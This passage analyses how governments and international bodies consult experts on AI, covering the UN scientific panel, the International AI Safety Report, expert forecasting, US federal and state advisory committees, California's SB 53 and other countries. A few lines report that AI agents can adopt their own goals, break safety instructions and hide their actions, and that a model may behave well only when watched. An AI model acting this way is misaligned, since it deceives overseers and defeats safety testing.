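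The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports over 60 virtual meetings in three months, plus three days together in person. If 40 people each attended two and a half one-hour online meetings a week for 13 weeks, they spent 1,300 hours, or about 160 working days, in those meetings. The three days in person add another 120. By this rough estimate, the panel used around 280 working days, more than a full-time year for one person, not counting time spent reading and writing. This would be a heavy burden for a small ministry's advisers, but it is tiny for the whole UN.

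The panel also needed staff. Its preliminary report lists 21 people, including nine rapporteurs, mostly from UN agencies, and three editors who answered to the members on content. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund gave money or help in kind. Nobody has published the amounts, so the panel's cost is unknown. Bengio credited the three days in Madrid in April with settling the report's structure and scope, and he asked governments to keep funding meetings in person, which suggests that the funding is not secure.

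Older scientific panels work much more slowly than the UN's AI panel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The climate panel takes six to seven years over each assessment, and the biodiversity panel takes about three. Governments help set these panels' questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries. The AI panel saves time by skipping most of these steps, but its work gets less checking. Oweke says its thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

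The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), as an advance unedited version on 21 September. The brief assesses the attack on Hugging Face and came out about two months after OpenAI's disclosure. The panel concluded that the attack showed neglect of basic cybersecurity, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Two months is quick for a body with 40 members on several continents, but it would be too slow for a decision like the US Commerce Department's block on two Anthropic models, which lasted only 18 days.

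### What the members could agree on

Scientists from rival countries agreed more easily than Ressa had expected. She told the General Assembly that getting 40 opinionated specialists to accept the same sentences was harder than overcoming differences between nations, even though the members included Russians, Chinese and Americans. According to UN Transcripts, she said at the launch that they wrote the text in about a month and a half.

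The members included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus, as she explained in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). They agreed, for example, that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A government with its own technical institute would learn little from such statements, but one without an institute gets a free summary that its rivals' scientists have also accepted, which it would struggle to get elsewhere.

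The need for agreement limited what the report said. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. This fits Bommasani's expectation that a process aimed at consensus will play down extreme possibilities. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) made the opposite complaint in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They saw no clear reason for emphasising frontier AI and catastrophic risk while covering the harms of existing systems in less depth. Both complaints could be right, since the members may have favoured some topics when choosing what to cover and then softened the wording of what they wrote about them.

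The panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. Its preliminary report states that no member had to endorse every point, but it doesn't identify the points that divided them or explain why. Tucker and her co-authors want the members to set out competing views and the evidence for each. They are hardly hostile to the panel, since they include a former member of the UN advisory body that proposed it.

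Other critics thought the members had made political choices without admitting it. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, pointed to a tension between worrying about the power of a few companies and favouring the rapid spread of AI, which poorer countries would have to buy largely from those companies. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compared the panel's definition of AI with earlier official ones and found that it no longer included the people who design the systems. A panel's choice of topics and words can influence a debate even when all its facts are correct.

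Bengio defended the refusal to recommend policies as a way to protect the science. He argued that mixing evidence with preferences distorts the evidence, citing the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries as an example. Recommendations are left to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for governments that first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. This arrangement probably helped the members agree, but it frustrated some of the people they were writing for. The main group of developing countries had asked for concrete recommendations, and journalists at the launch repeatedly asked what governments should do.

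It also means the panel has no particular decision to influence. No government asked for its advice before making a choice, and none has to respond to what it publishes. When a reporter asked what would happen if governments and companies ignored the panel, Ressa, speaking for herself, said the facts would have to go to citizens. Of the five questions to ask about a consultation, the UN can answer the first two well, but the other three hardly apply yet.

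### How independent the panel is

By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. The members' biographies list posts at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, but none at OpenAI or Anthropic. Four members would have little influence if the panel voted. When it seeks broad consensus instead, a few determined members can have more influence, because the others may weaken a sentence to keep their support. How much more depends on how many objections it takes to block a sentence, which the preliminary report does not specify.

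Excluding these four members would have left the panel with less knowledge of frontier models, and the panel has no power to demand information. Ressa said at the launch that only the developers can observe their systems in everyday use, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to disclose. Tucker and colleagues noticed the same dependence in the panel's evidence, which removing the four members would not fix. The panel warns that developers often assess the safety of their own products, yet it relies heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them.

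The UN's main safeguard is requiring members to declare any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Members also promise not to take instructions from governments or anyone else. The secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. But the preliminary report contains no individual declarations, so outsiders have to trust that someone has read and acted on them. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency puts members' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the climate panel keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. They also want rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

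In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A tie to a company's funder is weaker than a salary from the company, and it does not show which way a member would lean. The panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack, published four days before the report, severely criticized OpenAI and shows little sign that the ties made members lenient toward the company. However, the report showed that the UN's system had not made the ties public before a journalist did.

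Governments had some warning that this could happen. On the day of the vote, Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling differences of opinion. In June the European Union asked how the panel managed conflicts in practice, given how many members had links to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. The resolution that created the panel did not settle how the panel would make its rules. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text. Governments had also been unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy mandate, but that office now coordinates it.

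Company leaders could also be heard at the UN without seats on the panel. A separate AI for Good Global Commission was due to hold its first meeting in the same city on 8 July, the day after the Global Dialogue ended. Its members included the heads of Amazon and Nvidia, the president of Microsoft and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*. The chief executive of Salesforce co-chairs the commission, and his company's chief scientist sits on the scientific panel.

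### A panel that one chair can overrule

The *International AI Safety Report* handles agreement differently, because its writers do not need anyone's approval for each line. It grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Specialists in each topic write the text. An advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations comments on drafts, as do outside reviewers, some from companies and campaign groups. Bengio, who chairs this report too, has final responsibility for it.

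Disagreement therefore cannot block publication. The writers describe where researchers differ, and the first full edition came with a disclaimer that it did not represent the views of the chair or of any particular contributor or government. This process is faster and franker than negotiating a text, but readers have to trust the chair's judgement more. The same man also co-chairs the UN's panel, so the two panels' opinions are not independent. He is one of the most respected researchers in the field and has well-known views on AI's dangers.

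The United States took part in the first full edition. It commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version, TIME magazine reported in February 2026. China, Britain and the European Union supported the final version. The same government then voted against the UN panel nine days after the 2026 edition came out. The two bodies have different hosts, methods and ways of choosing members, so the American position more likely reflects a general reluctance to join international AI bodies than a flaw in either design. No other country's absence matters as much, because most of the leading developers are American.

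Yearly publication soon proved too slow, so the writers issued two shorter "key updates" between the annual editions, in October and November 2025, much as the UN panel later added thematic briefs. It is harder to find out what governments did with these publications. The organisers timed the full editions for international summits in Paris and New Delhi, where ministers certainly received them, but that is weak evidence that ministers used them. Showing that a finding changed a decision would take a minister's papers or a published reply.

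### Asking hundreds of experts for numbers

A panel can also collect expert views without seeking agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, runs a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of more than 300 computer scientists, company staff, economists and policy specialists. They answer a monthly survey about AI's future capabilities and effects, and the institute plans to continue for three years. It puts the same questions to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Members give their probabilities and reasons separately, without negotiating, so the results keep the full range of opinion. Because the questions are about things that will or will not happen, the institute can later check who was right.

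Estimates can differ widely. In the institute's 2022 tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among domain experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Participants had months to debate and prizes for persuasive arguments, but the two groups' estimates barely converged. More discussion would probably not have produced a consensus, and a panel that reported one would have hidden the disagreement.

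Experts can also be wrong as a group. In the same tournament, experts put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and superforecasters put it at 2.3%. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced results at that standard. Events given an 8.6% chance do sometimes happen, so this one result proves little about the experts' judgment. But the institute has since said of its newer panel that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The same experts might still turn out to be about right on AI's effects on jobs or safety, which are not the same as benchmark results.

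A little arithmetic shows why a larger panel would not fix this. Suppose each expert's forecast is off by the sum of two errors. One is shared by the whole profession and has a variance of 100, and the other is personal, independent and has a variance of 400. The average forecast of N experts then has an expected squared error of

100 + 400/N.

| Number of experts | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
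| 1 | 500 |
| 4 | 200 |
| 40 | 110 |
| 300 | 101 |

The first few experts remove most of the personal error, and adding a few hundred more barely reduces the error further. Getting the error below 100 requires reducing the part that experts share, for example by adding people who use different methods or giving more weight to those who have been right. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever all the experts share some of the error.

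So a panel can be worth consulting even if its median forecast is poor. A leader who plans only for the median will be unprepared if the faster forecasts come true. She would do better to ask what the most and least worried quarters of the panel expect, and which of the two has the better forecasting record. The underestimates also weaken the case for asking two trusted advisers instead, because those two probably share the profession's error and add errors of their own. On the invented figures, the average of their forecasts would have an expected squared error of 300.

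### Software that could make consulting cheaper

If the main constraint is experts' time, software might save some of it. In *PolicyPad*, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried this with people who write rules for how a chatbot should behave. They first watched nine experts in 19 workshops over 15 weeks and found that the group struggled to try out ideas quickly. They then built a shared document in which experts draft rules together while each tests how a model behaves under the current draft in made-up conversations. For example, a psychologist can see right away that a cautious-sounding rule makes the chatbot useless to someone in distress.

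Twenty-two experts in mental health and law used the tool in eight small groups. They got feedback faster, collaborated better and came up with novel rules. This is promising for a company that wants outside specialists to do more than comment on a finished policy. However, the trial did not test whether a company would adopt rules that cost it money. The method is also much better suited to questions about a model's behaviour, which can be tested in minutes, than to the question of whether to release the model.

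Other software helps people find common ground. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), over 5,000 people in Britain discussed political questions in small groups. Each person wrote an opinion privately, a language model drafted a group statement, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, so the model did slightly better than a person, and it was far cheaper. The groups also ended up less divided. But these were members of the public discussing values, and the system did not check facts. Experts who disagree about whether a model is dangerous need to find out who is right, and a statement they all like may not help them do so.

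The third use is reading replies to public consultations. A consultation can bring in tens of thousands, which officials may take months to sort. The British government built a tool called Consult, which uses a language model to find themes in the replies and assign each reply to them. In 2025 the government reported that Consult had sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Canada has also used language models to sort replies to a consultation on its AI strategy.

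Sorting replies by theme can lose the most important expert advice. Suppose 4,000 people write that they fear for their jobs and one engineer explains that a proposed safety test would not detect a model that behaves well only when watched. A list of themes ranked by frequency would put jobs first and might omit the engineer's point. Officials could reduce this risk by using some of the time saved to have a specialist read a sample of the rare replies. Software also makes it easier to write replies in bulk, so it may become harder to judge how many people are behind a theme.

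### Which obstacles are technical

Recruiting is easier than leaders might fear, at least for a body with the UN's prestige. A company or a small ministry would attract fewer applicants, and few people anywhere can test frontier models themselves. Speed is a constraint even for a standing panel. The UN took about ten months to get from the founding resolution to a first report, and then about two months to respond to an incident. A leader who must decide next week may need to phone five members instead of consulting all 40.

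A panel's access to secret data depends mostly on whether developers agree to share it, rather than on technical limits. US government testers already receive models before release, so developers can share them safely with some outsiders. But developers would have stronger reasons to refuse a panel that includes citizens of rival powers and employees of competitors. A smaller group with security clearance could examine the secret material and report its findings to the full panel, though the other members would have to trust the report without being able to check it. Someone would also have to persuade or compel the developers to cooperate.

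The remaining obstacles have little to do with knowledge or software. Publishing 40 declarations of interest would cost almost nothing, and other international bodies have done it for years. The United States could take part in both international efforts at trivial expense but has chosen not to. No government or company has to reply to the UN panel, the *International AI Safety Report* or the forecasters, so experts can spend several months writing advice that leaders may choose not to read. The EU's scientific panel at least has a formal channel for advising a regulator.

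## What national and state governments have done

A government that ignores the UN's panel may still take good advice at home, where it chooses whom to ask, how much to tell them and whether to reply. The fullest record of these choices comes from the United States, where presidents and governors have set up dozens of bodies to advise them on AI. President Trump has closed or remade several that he inherited.

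### The committees Trump inherited

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 called for a standing group of outside experts, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. On 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump returned to office, its members approved a draft report for his administration with ten priority areas. According to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025), they hoped to start a dialogue with his AI officials, and the first theme they listed was American competitiveness and innovation. They may have thought it the most important theme, and they may also have led with what they expected the new president to like, as advisers tend to do when they know a leader's opinion and want to be heard.

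The dialogue does not seem to have gone far. The federal standards agency's page on the committee, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, lists no upcoming meetings. The committee may still exist, but its members probably have little influence if they do not meet.

The Department of Government Efficiency eliminated the AI advisory committee at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, according to The Fulcrum's *Federal AI Advisory Committee Disbanded Under Trump's Executive Order*. The members had worked on using AI responsibly to make government more efficient. Cost is a weak explanation, since the members were volunteers and closing the committee probably saved little.

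NIST kept the AI Safety Consortium, through which it works with outside organisations, but dropped "safety" from the name, changed the scope and invited new members, as FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name* describes. The agency's deputy director said the aim was to encourage innovation. So the administration was willing to keep a body it had inherited once the body's work fitted the new priorities.

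The administration has cut expert panels generally, rather than singling out AI experts. It has terminated or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees, NPR (2026) reported, and former members complained that agencies such as NASA are now less accountable to the public. In April 2026 it also dismissed members of the independent board that oversees the National Science Foundation, according to PBS's *Trump fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* (2026). The most likely reason, though this is an inference, is that the White House saw little use in standing panels it had not chosen.

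### A science council of chief executives

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is the panel that reports most directly to the president. Trump relaunched it in January 2025 with room for 24 members from industry, academia and government (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). His order required members to have "diverse perspectives and expertise" (AERA, *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council*, 2026). He took 14 months to name the first 13 members.

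Almost all the members of President Trump's science advisory council, PCAST, are current or former chief executives of technology companies (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. At least nine members are billionaires, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*. The physicist John Martinis is the only university scientist.

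This broke with Trump's own past practice. Eight of the 15 people on his first-term council were university scientists, and only two of the seven from industry were chief executives. The other five ran research or technology at their companies. Taylor found a similar mix under Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden. PCAST's published roster lists a chemical engineer from Caltech and a geophysicist from MIT among Biden's co-chairs.

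It is reasonable to consult chief executives because they know what their companies plan to build and what it will cost, which professors mostly have to guess. But a head of research also knows a great deal about that, and a chief executive has a more direct duty to shareholders. The bigger problem is that so many members gain from rapid spending on AI, including chip makers, a cloud company, an AI developer and their investors. Two more members run nuclear and fusion companies, which could sell power to data centres. In Krishna and Morgan's model, extra experts who share a bias add nothing.

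David Sacks, the council's co-chair, stated the administration's incentive openly when he said the members would recommend policies to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. An administration with that goal might well prefer advisers who know how to compete in the field. The White House promised more appointments soon. If it gave all 11 remaining seats to university scientists, they would hold half the council.

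### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's Super Intelligence Force looks more like a cabinet committee than an expert panel. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, with three other officials as vice chairs. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* also lists as members Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, although according to Fortune the force reports to Wiles and Trump. The outside participants include Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, neither of whom is an AI researcher.

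Clayton defended the team's make-up by citing its "diverse skill sets" and shared commitment to American success in AI, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. The claim about skills is fair, since the chair and vice chairs run very different parts of the government and AI affects all of them. The shared commitment, however, implies that their views on AI do not differ much. People who share an aim can speak frankly to one another, which is valuable, but they are less likely to ask whether the aim is right.

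He also argued that speed makes the country safer, saying "the risk of not being first is high" because falling behind would increase the dangers from adversaries. If he is right, a long consultation is a risk. That would be a legitimate reason to keep the group small and official, but it would not explain why a group of that size has no working AI scientist.

#### Whom it plans to hear

The groups the task force plans to consult have changed since Trump announced it on 4 October. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the White House account of the first meeting, on 15 October, listed frontier developers and other AI companies, consumer protection groups, civil liberties advocates, industry stakeholders and law enforcement. It omits the religious organisations on Trump's original list and adds law enforcement and civil liberties groups. Neither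 list mentions university researchers or independent evaluators.

The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), so the lists of whom it will consult are promises that nothing requires it to keep. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires many outside panels to be balanced and open, but it generally exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials.

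At the first meeting, the members adopted a charter and commissioned a report on AI's risks from the president's science council. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). So the force's main source of scientific advice is the council of technology executives, who will assess risks from products that several of them build or supply. Sacks co-chairs the council that will produce the report and takes part in the force that requested it. The council could bring in outside specialists to do the work, which would make the report much more credible.

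#### What was already settled

Trump made some of the most important choices before the force began work, rejecting new regulation and backing a voluntary accord with AI companies. Before the force first met, officials said it would leave industry with the main responsibility for managing risk, according to Hindustan Times. A Justice Department memorandum of 13 October set up a task force within the department as the contact point for Clayton's group. Its lawyers are to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

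Other questions do seem open. The charter raises the possibility of legally requiring AI companies to report security breaches to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, though the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. It also calls for a report on civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the harm that too much regulation could do. Scott Kupor, one of the vice chairs, said the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work. He was considering independent audits that officials could verify, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. In the same interview, he argued against slowing AI development because rivals would continue theirs.

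The force may prove better at collecting facts than at consulting. Emil Michael, another vice chair, is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This would make the government less dependent on what developers choose to disclose. The force first took up the case of an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and its leaders told companies that week that they would not tolerate late reports. It is unclear whether any outside adviser would see the reports.

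#### Why October

Competition with China is the incentive with the most direct evidence, since Trump, Clayton and Kupor all cited the need to stay ahead. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* quotes Clayton as saying the president wanted a group to make sure "we stay the leaders".

Election timing is a plausible second incentive, but no official has admitted to it. NDTV describes AI as a volatile issue in the midterm elections and reports that lawmakers of both parties have noticed widespread opposition to data centres. The 120 days run from the first meeting to 12 February 2027, more than three months after the vote on 3 November. Candidates could therefore tell voters that a study was under way without having to defend its findings, which is one of the uses of research that Weiss described. Democrats made a similar charge. Representative Josh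 Gottheimer asked whether the force would produce real protections or just good publicity, but he was campaigning against the president's party at the time. The summer's AI security incidents also gave the White House an obvious practical reason to act.

### AI committees in 31 states

States employ fewer experts than the federal government and have made more use of temporary committees. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, searched for these committees in all 50 states, using up to 64 combinations of search terms for each and reading the top ten results. Legislatures or governors had set up committees in 31 states, and 18 of these states had published at least one report, with lengths ranging from 5 to 100 pages. Committees in some of the other 13 states may have been too new to publish anything.

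The states gave several reasons for wanting advice. Fifteen of the 18 reports listed responsible governance as a goal, 11 listed economic growth and 10 listed better government services. Most listed more than one, and the researchers could not tell which mattered most. Some reports clearly showed concern about industrial competition. Arkansas wanted to stay "at the forefront of AI innovation", and New Jersey's committee warned that using AI would become harder the longer the state delayed.

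To compare how much the reports discussed benefits and risks, the researchers scored each report on nine areas, such as health and education. A report got two points for discussing an area's benefits substantively, one for mentioning them in passing and none for leaving them out. Risks were scored the same way. With 18 reports, an area could score up to 36 for benefits and 36 for risks. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. No report mentioned any risk in agriculture. Across the areas, benefits scored higher than risks, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

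That result may understate how much the committees cared about risk. Migineishvili and colleagues also found that the reports mostly discussed bias, misinformation and similar risks in general terms, without tying them to a sector. A committee that wrote ten pages on biased algorithms and then listed uses of AI in farming, schools and hospitals could score higher on benefits than on risks in all three sectors. Some governors had also asked specifically how their agencies could use AI.

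For the second comparison, which did not depend on sectors, the researchers matched every risk that a report mentioned, however briefly, to the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of over 700 risks from 65 research documents.

| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
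| More inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 16% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0% |

The table gives 16% for cyberattacks and weapons, which matches three of the 18 reports, while the paper's text gives 13%, which doesn't match any whole number of reports. The gap is large with either figure. The gap in the last row is even more striking, because if each report had a 48% chance of mentioning AI that pursues its own goals, the chance of all 18 leaving it out would be less than one in 100,000.

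But the research documents are a demanding standard. The repository's compilers picked them because they classify AI risks, and nearly all were written to list as many risks as possible. A committee advising a governor on buying software has a different aim, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. They treat the repository as a guide to research on how people interact with computers, although it also covers several other fields. One researcher did most of the matching. If the committees had been compared with a different literature, such as public administration, they might have looked thorough, and it might have been the AI researchers who seemed to neglect procurement.

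State governments' responsibilities could also explain some of the gaps. States run benefit offices and police forces, where an AI system that works badly for one group does immediate harm, and most states have no means of testing a frontier model. That is a decent reason to stress unequal performance, but a poor one for saying nothing about AI systems that act against instructions, which could disrupt the water systems, hospitals and emergency services that states also run.

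#### Whom the committees heard, and what followed

Several committees recommended wide participation but did little of it themselves. New Jersey's report called for public engagement and attention to underserved communities. Of the 35 outsiders who informed it, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Kentucky's committee heard from officials, Microsoft and Google. Connecticut's committee heard more than 20 speakers over seven meetings.

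Migineishvili and colleagues' evidence cannot establish that the guest lists led to the emphasis on benefits, though they lean toward that view. They interviewed nobody, and a governor who wants growth might both invite companies and ask for a report on growth. A better test would compare committees with the same instructions but different guests.

It is also hard to judge how states used the advice, because so much of it was vague. Some committees called for laws against "misuse" without defining the word, and others recommended further study. Connecticut's proposed a permanent advisory committee. Vermont's gave clearer advice, recommending against new state regulation for the time being. An earlier study by Parinandi and colleagues found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. The committees may have helped, but a legislature that worries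 about AI is likely to create a committee and pass a law even if the committee has no effect on the law.

### California's working group and the law that followed

The path from advice to law is easier to trace in California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The same month he asked three people for a report on AI guardrails: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version in June.

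*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* credits 23 authors, all from those three institutions, and lists none of them under an AI company's name. Their disciplines ranged from computer science to law. Some still had commercial interests in AI. Li had co-founded a start-up, World Labs, and Percy Liang, a senior adviser, had co-founded another, Together AI. Li had also publicly opposed the bill that Newsom vetoed, which fits the prediction that leaders pick advisers whose aims are close to theirs.

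The group did more to find opposing views than its membership suggests. The 24 outside reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported the vetoed bill, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many forecasts of catastrophe. The group then invited comments and described the changes it made in response. It kept the scope narrow, leaving out jobs and the environmental effects of data centres, and took no position on any particular bill.

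Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law closely matches the group's advice, except on one major point.

| The group's advice | Senate Bill 53 |
|---|---|
| Require developers to publish safety information | Large developers must publish a safety framework and reports on new models |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protects employees who report catastrophic risks |
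| Collect reports of harmful events | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office |
| Encourage outside evaluation | Developers must disclose how they use outside evaluators, but need not use any |
| Set thresholds that can change | Uses computing power and revenue, with a yearly review of the definitions |

Newsom's office presented the law as a response to the group's recommendations, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he had drawn on them when he expanded it in July 2025. The group cannot take credit for the whistleblower protections in the table, which Wiener had put into his bill in February, before the draft report came out. The publication and reporting duties came later, so the group is much more likely to have influenced those. A version of the bill from that summer also required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed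 this requirement before the final vote.

This consultation does well on all or nearly all of the five questions. Although the group had no power to demand developers' private test results, Newsom asked for advice before the next bill took shape, and the law changed in ways that match the advice. His incentive must partly be inferred. The veto had drawn criticism from people worried about AI's dangers, and a respected group gave him a way to act without adopting a bill that much of the industry in his state opposed. He may have wanted both political cover and good advice. Boswell's categories of symbolic and practical use overlap in cases like this one.

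### Canada, Australia, Britain and China

In September 2025, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, gave a task force of more than two dozen people from companies, universities and other organisations 30 days to gather ideas for a new national strategy. He called the exercise a "sprint" and held a public consultation in October, which drew over 11,000 responses. Unlike many leaders, he consulted before deciding, but critics said in an open letter that a month was too short and that business had too much weight. The task force's themes included adoption, investment and the growth of Canadian companies, which suggests that industrial competition was the main incentive, though safety and public trust were also among them.

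Australia planned a permanent expert panel but then abandoned it. In 2024, a temporary group of 12 experts advised ministers on mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, and the government set aside money for a permanent advisory body. It spent more than a year choosing members before dropping the idea. In late 2025, it announced an AI Safety Institute inside the government and published a national plan that relied on existing laws instead of the mandatory safeguards. By then, ministers were emphasizing productivity and investment. A permanent panel that shared the earlier group's views might have criticized the new plan, which may be partly why the government abandoned the panel, but this is only a guess.

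In 2023 Britain wound up its AI Council, a standing panel of outside experts, and built the in-house team that became the AI Security Institute. An in-house institute has clear advantages for a minister, because its staff work full time, can hold security clearances and can test a model before release. These advantages answer several good-faith objections to wide consultation. Ministers have most consistently given security as their reason. When they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, they also said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

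That change shows the weakness of relying on employees. Ministers can redirect them or silence them, as US officials did when they told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments. An outside panel can at least publish its objections if a government drops a subject. It is probably best to have both, with the institute supplying test results and the panel free to explain what the results mean.

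Britain also shows that a narrow consultation can have a large effect. In 2024 the government asked the technology investor Matt Clifford to write a plan for using AI to raise growth. In January 2025 it published his 50 recommendations with a reply to each, and accepted nearly all of them in full. Few diverse panels get such a complete response. It helped that Clifford's aims were close to the government's, and the publication of the replies on the same day as the advice suggests that the two sides had settled most of it beforehand. People with other priorities, such as artists worried about copyright, had to make their case afterwards.

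China's Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 or so officials, holds regular study sessions at which a specialist lectures and the members discuss the subject. Gao Wen of Peking University lectured at a session on AI in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured at another in April 2025. The first came more than a year after China published its national AI plan, so it could have shaped how officials carried out the plan but not the original decision. According to official accounts of the 2025 session, President Xi Jinping spoke about technological self-reliance and controlling risks, which suggests that both are incentives to consult experts. State media reported his remarks at length but did not publish Zheng's lecture, so outsiders cannot compare the advice with what Xi decided.

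## Who is heard: counts of witnesses, public comments and meetings

Some governments publish a good deal about whom they listen to, although China's Politburo does not publish what its lecturers tell it. The US Congress prints the names and affiliations of its witnesses, federal agencies post most of the written comments they receive, and the European Union and Britain list many of their senior officials' meetings. Researchers have used these records to count who reaches decision-makers, and the results depend heavily on the channel. Companies and their associations accounted for most of the European Commission's recorded meetings on AI in 2023, but companies sent only about a quarter of the longer comments on American AI policy.

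### Almost sixty years of congressional witnesses

The largest count covers congressional hearings on every subject. For *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You collected the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. They matched the affiliations against a list of over a million organisations and sorted the witnesses into 18 types.

| Affiliation | Share of witnesses |
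|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 25.0% |
| State and local government | 10.6% |
| Congress and its support agencies | 9.8% |
| Membership associations | 9.4% |
| Corporations | 8.9% |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% |
| Non-profits | 7.5% |
| Trade associations | 6.5% |
| Labour unions | 2.3% |
| All other types | 11.6% |

Congress now hears about a fifth as many witnesses as it did in the late 1970s, though the share who are researchers has gradually grown. A committee's chair has the final say over most invitations, but the minority party can call its own witnesses on at least one day of hearings.

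Ban and colleagues counted words associated with analysis in about 20 years of House transcripts to see whether a witness's affiliation affects what Congress learns. Federal officials and researchers used the most of these words, while religious groups and citizens without an affiliation used the fewest. Officials used only about 32 more than those citizens in an average testimony of 1,923 words. The measure is also crude, since a witness can use analytical words without analysing anything.

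Committees invite different people depending on how far the chair has committed to a policy. Ban and colleagues compared House hearings on a specific bill with exploratory hearings, where the committee was still learning about a subject. Hearings on a bill had more witnesses of more types, and a larger share of them came from unions, trade associations and membership associations. Federal officials, researchers and corporations had larger shares at exploratory hearings. The proposed explanation is that a chair without a bill can still use evidence about what would work, while a chair with a bill needs to know who will support it and wants to build a case for it.

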